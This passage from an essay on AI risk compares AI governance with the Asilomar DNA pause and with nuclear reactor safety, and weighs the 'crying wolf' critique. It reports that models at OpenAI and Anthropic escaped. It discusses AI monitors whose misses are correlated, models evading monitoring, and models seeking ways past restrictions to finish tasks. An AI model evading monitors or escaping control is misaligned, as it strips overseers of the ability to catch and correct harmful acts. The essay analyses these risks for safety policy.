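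The biologists had an easier task than the AI companies. About 150 people could meet in one place, most American laboratories relied on the same government funder, and every known laboratory observed the pause. Their experiments were easy to postpone, and the danger was fairly easy to test with mice and volunteers. AI companies compete for investors, and they and the US government also worry about China. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training after their models escaped, but OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. By early October it had cancelled its latest model and stopped training its most advanced ones, The News International reported.

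In one respect, AI is easier to control than recombinant DNA was. Biologists could join DNA in almost any laboratory, but training a leading model takes so many chips that only a few companies can do it, and governments know who they are. Once a company has trained a model, however, it can copy and run the model for a tiny fraction of the training cost.

Sceptics of AI risk often note that the fear at Asilomar proved largely unfounded, without mentioning that people learned this because researchers tested the fear and then did hundreds of millions of experiments. Nobody has an equivalent test for a system more capable than its makers. AI companies could still use a pause to run narrower tests, such as checking whether their monitoring can catch a model that is trying to avoid it.

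### The reactor comparison

Robinson has a good reason to want AI companies to resemble nuclear plants. Reactor engineers assume that parts and people will fail, so they install several layers of protection. The history of reactors also shows how those layers can fail together. Suppose a developer uses two AI monitors, each of which misses 1 harmful act in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same act 1 time in 10,000. But if the second monitor is built on the same model and misses half of what the first one misses, both will miss 1 act in 200. Thousands of copies of one model may also share a weakness.

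Most AI companies still judge their own models, and METR could study Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the government split it up.

The world's nuclear reactors have run for about 21,000 reactor-years, so people can check an estimated accident rate against experience. AI has no comparable record, because companies replace their leading models every few months and a safe year with one model is little evidence about the safety of a more capable one. Unlike a reactor, a model may also search for a way past its restrictions because that would help it finish a task. People can still learn from a meltdown, so the comparison with nuclear power works much better for AI accidents on the scale of Chernobyl than for extinction.

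### Crying wolf

Critics of AI warnings often invoke the fable of the boy who cried wolf, arguing that if people keep announcing disasters that never come, the public should stop listening. For example, OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 over a danger that did not appear when it released the model. The critics have a point, since someone whose predictions keep failing deserves less trust.

The usual reply to the charge of crying wolf is that the wolf does come at the end of the story. A few false alarms make the boy unreliable, but they don't show that there are no wolves. Even sensible alarms about a rare disaster will usually turn out to be false. If a disaster would do 1,000 times as much harm as the precaution that prevents it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 1,000. A town that followed this rule perfectly might see hundreds of false alarms for every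 real one.

This reply is convincing for precautions with few downsides, such as letting outside evaluators examine a model before its release, but much weaker for those with large downsides. Stopping AI research for decades, for example, could do harm by delaying medical treatments. If that harm were a tenth as great as the harm from the disaster, even a halt that was certain to work would be justified only if the chance of disaster exceeded 10%.

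False alarms can also make people stop listening. If each one loses a tenth of the remaining audience, about 35% would still be listening after ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Alarmed researchers therefore have a practical reason to say which model they are worried about, what it might do and by when, and to admit it if that hasn't happened by then. Their critics have to judge each person by that person's own record. A false alarm about GPT-2 in 2019 is evidence about the people who raised it, but it has almost no bearing on Hubinger's estimate in 2026.
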